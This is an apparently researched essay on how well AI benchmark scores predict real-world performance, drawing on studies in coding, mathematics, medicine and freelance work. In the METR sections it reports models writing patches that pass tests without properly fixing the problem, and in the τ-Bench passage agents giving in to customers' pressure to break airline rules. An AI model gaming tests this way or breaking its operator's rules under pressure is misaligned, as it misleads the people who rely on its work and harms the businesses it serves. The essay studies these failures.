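If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, ten attempts give a 1% chance of at least one success and 1,000 give 63%. But the extra attempts only help if someone can recognise the successful one. A proof checker can do this with little computation, so a model can be valuable even if it nearly always fails. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. These figures exaggerate the benefit of using more agents because they assume independent attempts, whereas real agents share ideas and repeat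 each other's mistakes.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the October success rate at 372 out of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, counting partial solutions. A bet that some of the problems would be at least partly solved was almost certain to win, even though a bet on any particular one would usually have lost. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within four days of the release.

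Even a complete formal proof may not give mathematicians the understanding they want. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, could not read the paper without AI help. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that another of the proofs buries its key idea and that the Lean version gives no understanding. A forecast that AI would prove hard theorems by late 2026 was correct, but a forecast that it would explain them well would have needed different evidence.

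### METR's maintainer study

Software tests leave out even more. Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, but sound tests also fail to check much of what a project needs from new code. In a study of how much this matters, published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by humans without being told which were which.

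The projects had originally accepted all the human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. Some rejections must therefore reflect differences of opinion or changed standards. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get 50%. The human patches all passed the automatic grader, so its scores needed no adjustment.

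Merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's scores after the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that AI patches passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% without the adjustment, or 33% with it. The maintainers would therefore have rejected about six in ten passing patches before the adjustment and four in ten after it, which METR summarizes as roughly half.

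The adjustment adds some uncertainty that METR's standard error leaves out. The 68% figure comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 issues, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 19%. It seems safe to conclude that tests overstate how many patches are ready to merge, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

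The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for not following the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

METR also estimated time horizons from both kinds of result.

| Model | Horizon by automatic grader | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
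| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Using the maintainers' decisions instead of the automatic grader changes the models' ranking as well as their horizons. GPT-5 ranks second by the automatic grader but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. These horizons are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, and small differences in the last column could be noise.

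The evidence that merge rates improve more slowly than the grader's scores is weak. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but with a standard error of 5.5 this difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR included only models that had led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, merge rates appeared to rise faster than the grader's scores. Forecasters therefore have little reason to assume a slower rate of improvement, although they do have good reason to lower their estimate of how many patches maintainers would accept.

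METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The models had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The result applies best to people who want to merge an agent's first draft unrevised. It also makes METR slightly less surprised by its own earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down.

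### How training can widen the gap

When a check covers only part of what users want, training on it can produce more results that pass without being good. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task. It writes 30 good patches, 10 that pass the tests but that a maintainer would reject, and 60 that fail. All 40 passing patches get the same reward. If training increases both kinds of passing patch in equal proportion until every attempt passes, the model will write 75 good patches and 25 bad ones. The pass rate will have risen from 40% to 100%, but the share of good patches only from 30% to 75%, so the gap between them will have grown from 10 points to 25. The gap will grow more than this if bad solutions that pass are easier to find than good ones.

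In METR's results, the gap between passing the tests and being fit to merge widened with some models and narrowed with another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, fewer patches failed the tests, but many of the additional passing patches were of poor quality, and the merge rate hardly improved. The next model in the series, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved code quality. Developers can apparently narrow the gap when they work on what the tests omit. METR did not examine how Anthropic trained the models, so the study can't show whether training on tests caused the earlier changes.

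Mathematics has a similar gap. In MathArena's BrokenArXiv test, models receive false versions of theorems from recent papers and a request to prove them. A model passes if it points out the error or admits that it can't prove the statement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% on contests with a final answer but only 4.5% on BrokenArXiv. Most contest problems have an answer to find, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model will notice an impossible request.

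### Do verifiable tasks give better forecasts?

Forecasts can be wrong even when the target task can be checked automatically. Programs can score both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the AI Digest forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and much too low for Cybench.

Nor do scores always rise fastest where checking is strictest. The table compares two OpenAI models on MathArena in May 2026.

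| Benchmark | What the model must produce | Who or what grades it | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer contests | A short answer | A program | 82.3% | 92.3% |
| ArXivMath | A short answer to a research question | A program | 67.0% | 74.1% |
| ArXivLean | A formal proof | Lean | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| USAMO 2026 | A written proof | AI jury, then human review | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| BrokenArXiv | A refusal to prove a false statement | An AI judge | 37.7% | 71.7% |

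The largest gain came on a task with an AI judge, while the task with the strictest check showed no gain. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, and ArXivLean is too small to show a modest gain, so the table doesn't show that the type of check makes no difference. But it does show that a strict check doesn't guarantee fast progress. Models also do worse on Kangaroo, a picture-based contest for middle-school students, than its difficulty for humans would suggest, even though a program can mark the answers.

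AI performance can also improve quickly on tasks that are hard to check automatically. Scores on written proofs for mathematical olympiads went from under 5% for most models to 98% in a year. Outside mathematics, scores have also risen quickly on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge AI agents' work on real freelance projects. Such improvement can happen because models carry over skills from other training, or because developers find new ways to reward good work.

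A task can also become easier to check. When Petrov and colleagues asked three AI models to grade the 2025 proofs, two gave far too many points, in one case about 22 times as many as the human experts. The third came closer but graded solutions from its own developer, OpenAI, too favorably. A year later, GPT-5.4's grades for three models' USAMO proofs were all within one percentage point of the final human scores. The human reviewers checked grades that an AI jury had already proposed, which may have increased the agreement. Other AI graders still made serious errors. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66% when the human score was 47%.

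AI is also getting better at translating written proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered in November 2026. A forecaster who classifies a task as hard to verify today is therefore assuming that future graders won't make it much easier. That assumption may be safer in fields such as law or design than in mathematics, where experts usually agree on whether a proof is correct and developers can test an AI grader against their verdicts.

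## What goes wrong between the test and real use?

A system can pass a sound test and still disappoint the people who use it. Real cases may differ from the test cases, and the inputs may be worse. The system may lack context that the test supplied. People may decide what to tell it and whether to follow its advice. They may also judge success differently, as the maintainers in METR's study did when they rejected code that had passed every test. Studies in medicine and software have measured how much these differences matter, and in several cases the gap between test results and real use has since narrowed.

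### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment makes survival more likely. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

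*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. At the threshold examined, it raised an alert during 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis.

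Part of the gap arose because Epic and the University of Michigan team measured success using different definitions of sepsis and when it begins. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's IHPI, reports that one of the researchers didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong. But the team considered the billing codes Epic had relied on imprecise and not what matters to patients. A billing code shows that the hospital recognised sepsis at some point, so a model can predict the code well by picking up signs that doctors are already treating the patient, when a warning no longer helps.

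The model's performance also depended on the patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where there were more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across all external studies. The model could therefore match Epic's figure at some hospitals, but a hospital that relied on that figure could have ended up with a model that did worse than chance.

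Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version as learning from each hospital's own data and predicting sepsis by an international clinical definition instead of billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 in a study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model, so this result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

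The second version still produced many false alarms. Even a model with a good AUC can do this when the disease is rare. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 15% of other patients, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.9 allows. If 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it will flag 56 of them and about 140 of the others, so 29% of its alerts will be right. If only 20 have sepsis, it will flag 16 of them and 147 others, so only 10% will be right. An accurate forecast of the AUC is therefore little help in predicting whether nurses will find the alerts worth answering.

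### Unreadable photographs in Thai clinics

Google built a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The system had performed about as well as specialists on stored images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed its use at eleven clinics in Thailand and interviewed the nurses (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The nurses had previously assessed the photographs themselves, with varying skill, before sending them to an eye doctor.

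In the first six months the nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% of them as too poor to grade. Its developers had made it strict to avoid unsafe guesses. A dark room widens the pupil so that the camera can see the retina, but most of the clinics couldn't darken the room, and the nurses had many patients to photograph in a short time. Patients whose images were rejected were usually referred to a specialist, which meant another trip. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

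A test that uses only readable images doesn't show how many images a system will reject in real use. If a system is right about 95% of the images it accepts but accepts only 79%, it gives a correct result for 75% of all images. A forecaster who knew only the accuracy figure would have overestimated the share of correct results by 20 percentage points, even if that figure was right.

The system's accuracy seems to have held up better than its ability to handle the clinics' photographs. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that it was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. Specialists reviewed every image as a precaution. Some 31.5% of patients got a referral, but that figure combines referrals for eye disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how much the problem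 with the photographs had shrunk.

### The Oxford trial of AI medical advice

Poor photographs are easy to spot, but when a member of the public asks a language model for medical advice, information can be lost without anyone noticing. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain.

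Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a student suddenly develops a very severe headache. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

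When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

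Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to find out where the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

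The second loss happened when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better at picking the right suggestion than if they had chosen at random.

A rough calculation shows why a better exam score might not help much. The models knew a relevant condition about 95% of the time. They mentioned one about 72% as often as they knew one, and users named one at most half as often as the models mentioned it:

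0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34.

A model that knew every answer would raise the result only to 36% if nothing else changed. This estimate is simplified, because users could also name a condition that the model never mentioned. But it suggests that developers would gain far more by improving how models ask questions and explain their answers.

Llama 3 did best when tested alone, but Command R+ did best in conversation with users, though each conversation figure has a margin of error of about six points. To see whether a benchmark could have predicted the results with users, Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models usually passed, but their scores on the questions about each scenario's conditions had almost no correlation with how well users did on that scenario. In several cases, a model scored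 above 80% on the questions while its users had a success rate below 20%.

Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists in both cases.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its figures describe models that are now old. The participants were also healthy people acting out a scenario, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it with either more or less care. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people who use those models will get better results.

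### What Microsoft's simulated cases leave untested

Newer systems are better at diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, software that directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors. The system starts with little information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its ideas before giving a diagnosis. This is much closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam is. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Microsoft's Dominic King says AI now passes such exams easily, but patients don't arrive "with a nice summary".

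The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. General physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

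These results are strong evidence that the system can decide what to ask, but weaker evidence about what happens when a patient answers. In the benchmark, which Microsoft first described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a second language model reveals the relevant parts of the case record on request. A real patient might forget when the pain started, misunderstand a question or keep quiet about drinking.

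Bean and colleagues repeated the Oxford trial with a language model playing each participant. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real ones. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people found hard. Their success in choosing an action was only weakly related to people's success on the same scenario, and for naming conditions there was no relation. Microsoft's simulation answers questions from a record, while Oxford's also had to make the final decision, but neither can show how a worried person will behave.

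Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians rather than teams of specialists, and didn't measure whether patients would recover sooner. Difficult published cases also come from seriously ill people, so results on them give little indication of how often the system would alarm a healthy person. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. That would test the system on real patients' accounts of their symptoms, but agreement with physicians would not show that its advice improves anyone's health.

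### METR's trial with experienced developers

Programmers are much better able than patients to judge an AI system's answers, but in early 2025 AI tools slowed some of them down as well. In a randomised trial published that July, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

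The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 71 minutes with it, rather than the expected 46. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so users' own impressions can be as misleading as a benchmark.

Missing context is one likely explanation. After five years on a project, a developer knows which parts of the code are fragile, what other contributors expect and why someone rejected an obvious solution. Much of this isn't written down, so the AI couldn't use it. The developers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its work. METR thought several factors had probably contributed, but the trial couldn't separate their effects. These factors may not apply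 to people working on unfamiliar code, where an AI system's general knowledge is more useful.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study whose results suggest the opposite. In February 2026 METR concluded that newer models probably speed developers up considerably. It couldn't say by how much, because AI had become useful enough to undermine the experiment. Some developers declined to take part because they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

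Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% of the time across all ten. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment will show a saving of only 8%. METR therefore thinks the true acceleration was larger than its raw data suggested.

Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure. Suppose three tasks would each take an hour by hand. If agents work on them side by side and finish after 90 minutes, each task appears to have taken 50% longer, even though the developer has completed three hours' work in half the time. METR is now exploring other methods, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents produce.

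The 2025 trial showed that benchmark scores and the developers' own expectations had both overstated how useful AI was at the time. Anyone who took the slowdown as a forecast for 2026 underestimated AI, because the trial tested a particular set of tools and did not measure how quickly they would improve.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index shows an even faster change. An agent succeeds on one of its freelance projects if people judge its work at least as good as the work of the professional a client paid to do the project. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By then, the best models could solve about three-quarters of the items in SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who expected agents to do as well on freelance work as on that coding benchmark would have been wrong by more than 70 percentage points.

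In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the roughly 21% that its announcement lists for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Someone who had concluded from the 2.5% score that agents would be useless for freelance work for years would also have been badly wrong.

The first result was still a good measure of what agents could do at the time. In October 2025, a client who handed a typical project to an agent would almost certainly have got unsatisfactory work, however well agents scored on coding tests. But the low score was a poor guide to the following year because it didn't show how close the agents were to succeeding. An agent that gets nine steps out of ten right and fails the last can score the same as one that can't begin. A modest improvement at each step can therefore produce a large jump in finished work, as on the task with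 ten-digit answers, where one wrong digit spoiled the result. With 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 83% to 96% would raise the chance of finishing from about 2% to 44%.

The new score of 41.3% means that agents still fell short on almost 59% of the projects, and a client can't know in advance which ones. If an expert needs several hours to check the work, an agent that succeeds two times out of five may save the client little. The index also compares only finished products, whereas freelancers may have to work out what a client wants and change the work when the client dislikes it. A forecast of how many freelancers agents will replace can't simply use the score, because it would have to allow for these differences and for further progress.

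There is no general rule for how quickly the gap between test results and real use will close. Epic changed its definition of sepsis and began to train its model at each hospital, and the model's AUC rose. On freelance work, better agents apparently closed much of the gap within 13 months. But a better retinal model won't fix the lighting in a Thai clinic where the room is too bright for good photographs, although developers could build a model that copes better with poor ones.

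### When a test understates what AI can do

Tests can also make a system look worse than it will be in use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples found by reading agents' logs, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. A final score shows only that an agent failed, but a log can show that it lacked a piece of software or ran out of time.

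Tests often understate what an agent can do in real use because evaluators usually stop it after a certain number of tokens, steps or minutes. On a set of simulated cyberattacks, performance rose by about the same amount each time the token budget grew by a given factor, up to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 500,000 tokens would miss the gains from a budget 100 times larger. Those gains matter a great deal in a forecast of what a determined attacker could do, though not to a user who would never pay for more tokens.

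The software around the model can also hold it back. In many evaluations, tool-use errors account for at least half of the failures. Researchers raised results on one cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the standard set-up. Better agent software improved leading models' results on SWE-bench by up to 20%. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's diagnostic software raised the accuracy of ordinary models from various companies by an average of 11 percentage points. Someone who tested only the models would have underestimated what a hospital could build with them.

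On web tasks, agents often get stuck on pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Whether this makes the score misleading depends on the kind of use being forecast. An agent that works alone will meet the same obstacles in real use, so the failures should count. If a person is present to solve the puzzle in a few seconds, a low score may hide the agent's ability to do the rest of the task. Scores may also hardly move over time while agents improve at everything else, then jump once someone removes the obstacle.

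Faulty tasks can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and a second language model plays the customer. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Some had errors in the flight database, some gave the simulated customer unclear instructions, and others required the agent to break the airline's own rules.

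An agent's score was the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts. This metric is strict, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score only 59% if its attempts were independent. Across 13 models, the average score was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks.

This correction is probably in the right direction, but its size depends on the researchers' judgment of which tasks were faulty. The two averages imply an average score of just 1.6% on the excluded tasks. The researchers started their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, so removing the ones they judged faulty was bound to raise the average. If some of those tasks were merely hard, 40.0% is too high. A team at Amazon independently checked the same benchmark and agreed that 20 of the 25 were faulty. Excluding only those 20 would give an average of about 34%, if agents scored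 as low on the five disputed tasks as on the other 20.

Even the corrected score didn't show how often an agent gave in to customers who pressed it to break the rules. The simulated customer did this on 13 of the sound tasks, for example by demanding an undeserved refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline whose customers argued more often than the simulated ones could have found GPT-4 Turbo much more expensive.

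## Does a high overall score predict performance on an untested kind of task?

Many kinds of work have no benchmark, so a forecaster has only models' scores on other tasks. Those scores are still useful, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across pairs of benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, the median rank correlation is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

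### Correlations and factors

Suppose that many models have taken three tests. A correlation matrix lists how closely each pair of tests agrees.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Coding | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Law | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

A factor is a hidden quantity that would explain these correlations. Suppose each model has a single general ability that correlates at 0.9 with its mathematics score, 0.8 with coding and 0.7 with law. If the tests had nothing else in common, mathematics and coding would correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the other two pairs would also match the table. Statisticians call 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 the tests' loadings. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores on that test that the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 49%.

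With only three tests, a single factor can nearly always be made to fit, so a good fit means little. With twelve tests, just 12 loadings have to account for 66 correlations, so a good fit is much more informative.

To predict performance on a new kind of task from an overall score, a forecaster needs the task's loading, which is its correlation with general ability. If the loading is 0.7, general ability explains about half of the differences between models on that task, but if it is 0.2, only 4%. Nobody can calculate the loading of a task that no model has attempted, so the forecaster has to assume that it is similar to the loadings of the old tests.

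### Zhu's prediction test

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested how well scores on one set of benchmarks predict scores on another. The data come from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model in the same way. Zhu used twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work), τ²-Bench (conversations in which an agent has to use tools) and τ³-Banking (banking procedures). The other eight cover areas such as scientific knowledge, physics and instruction following.

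All pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. By a standard statistical rule, there was only one factor, so the four economic benchmarks did not count as measuring a separate ability.

Zhu then asked whether the other benchmarks could predict a model's economic scores. The method, called leave-one-benchmark-out, used the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks:

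1. Choose one economic benchmark as the target and remove its scores from the predictors.
2. Split the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
3. In the other four groups, summarise the remaining eleven benchmarks as an average or as a few factors, and fit a formula that links this summary to the target score.
4. Use the formula to predict the target scores of the group set aside, and record the errors.
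5. Repeat until each group has been set aside once, then move on to the next economic benchmark.

| Information used for the prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| First factor alone | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors and details of the model | 80% |

A plain average did almost as well as any more elaborate method. The first factor did badly on its own, and Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine its direction. Forecasting from an average therefore seems safer than forecasting from a calculated "general factor", even though the two are closely related.

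The advantage of three factors over the average is small and depends on the type of formula. It appeared with both kinds of linear formula that Zhu tried, but with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks worse than the average did. The tree methods were less accurate overall, probably because 96 cases is a small sample for them, so their results don't refute the linear result, but they are a reason not to rely on the extra four points.

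### Why 77% is too optimistic for a new task

The third step of the procedure uses other models' scores on the target benchmark. Zhu's result therefore applies to a new model on an existing test. An untested kind of task has no scores to fit a formula to, so a forecaster would have to guess how hard the task is and how strongly it depends on general ability.

The predictors also included close relatives of the targets. When Terminal-Bench v2.1 was the target, the predictors still included the other three economic benchmarks and the closely related Terminal-Bench Hard. τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking also belong to one family. Zhu acknowledges that withholding all the economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test. Even that test could only have shown whether some benchmark scores predict others, because the study contains no results from real work. Gevers and Daelemans tried to predict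 performance on eight other tasks from common-sense scores and succeeded much less consistently.

A third problem is that the models differ greatly in age. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a 2026 model will outscore one from 2024 on almost any two tests. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the main factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, and its 95% interval includes zero.

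Overall scores are much better for telling generations of models apart than for helping a buyer choose between close competitors. Suppose this month's models differ only half as much as the whole group, which makes their variance 25% of the group's. The average left 23% of the group's variance unexplained. If the errors stay the same size, they will account for 23 of those 25 percentage points, and the same formula will explain only about 8% of the variance among this month's models.

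### One scale for many benchmarks

In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto turned the general pattern into a forecasting method they called observational scaling laws. They used existing models from many developers instead of training a family of small models, and described each model by a few numbers that summarise its benchmark scores. Zhu reports that they found these numbers could forecast how well models would do as agents.

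Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and used a single number. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method estimates all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. It can therefore compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

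On this scale GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, and the best models were gaining about 0.55 a year. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a steepness of 2, the formula gives GPT-5 a score of 33%. A model one year further along the trend would score 60%.

The formula explained 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40, but Ho and colleagues had fitted it to those same scores. Their comparison with METR's time horizons is a better test, because they fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability number explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, while the median single benchmark explained 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks include a lot of programming. Combining many tests seems to cancel out some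 of their peculiarities, though the wide range of model ages also improves the result.

A single overall score doesn't capture every difference between models. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability implied, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a weak second dimension of the same kind, on which Claude models stand out for doing well on agent tasks and less well on vision and mathematics.

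That essay also offers two explanations for the general dimension. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Both explanations produce similar correlations, but they lead to different forecasts for a task that nobody has trained models to do. If there is one underlying ability, a high overall score is good evidence that a model will do well on the new task, but if there are many, the score mostly shows how many things the developer has worked on. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second view, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

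### When tests agree because they share a format

Benchmark results can also agree because their questions are posed and marked in the same way. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks after excluding those with saturation or formatting problems. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks were about as similar to rankings on knowledge benchmarks as to rankings on other reasoning benchmarks, which fits the idea of a general factor.

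For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, they also compared the effects of concept and format. The formats were multiple-choice questions, free answers checked by a program against a fixed solution, and free answers marked by an AI judge. Sharing a format predicted a stronger correlation between two benchmarks (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept did (0.138). When they separated only the AI-judged tests from all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the positive effect of concept disappeared. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-answer tests of refusal.

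An overall score built mostly from short questions with fixed answers may exaggerate how well models will do on open-ended work. It may also be a poor guide to behaviour such as bias and refusal. Different tests of these behaviours often had correlations with each other near or below zero, and models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove the tests are bad, because safety may consist of several unrelated things.

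### ARC-AGI-3 as a natural experiment

A new test, ARC-AGI-3, offered a chance to see how well overall scores predict performance on an unfamiliar kind of task. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two completed.

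The score depends on efficiency. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets (1/2)², or 25%, for that level. The foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so even the slowest success earns about 4%. A model that scores below 1% therefore completed almost nothing.

The table combines Epoch AI's index, on which GPT-5 scores 150, with official ARC-AGI-3 scores from the launch paper and ARC Prize's *Results* and *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

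| Model | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 0.10% |
| Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 0.32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 0.40% |
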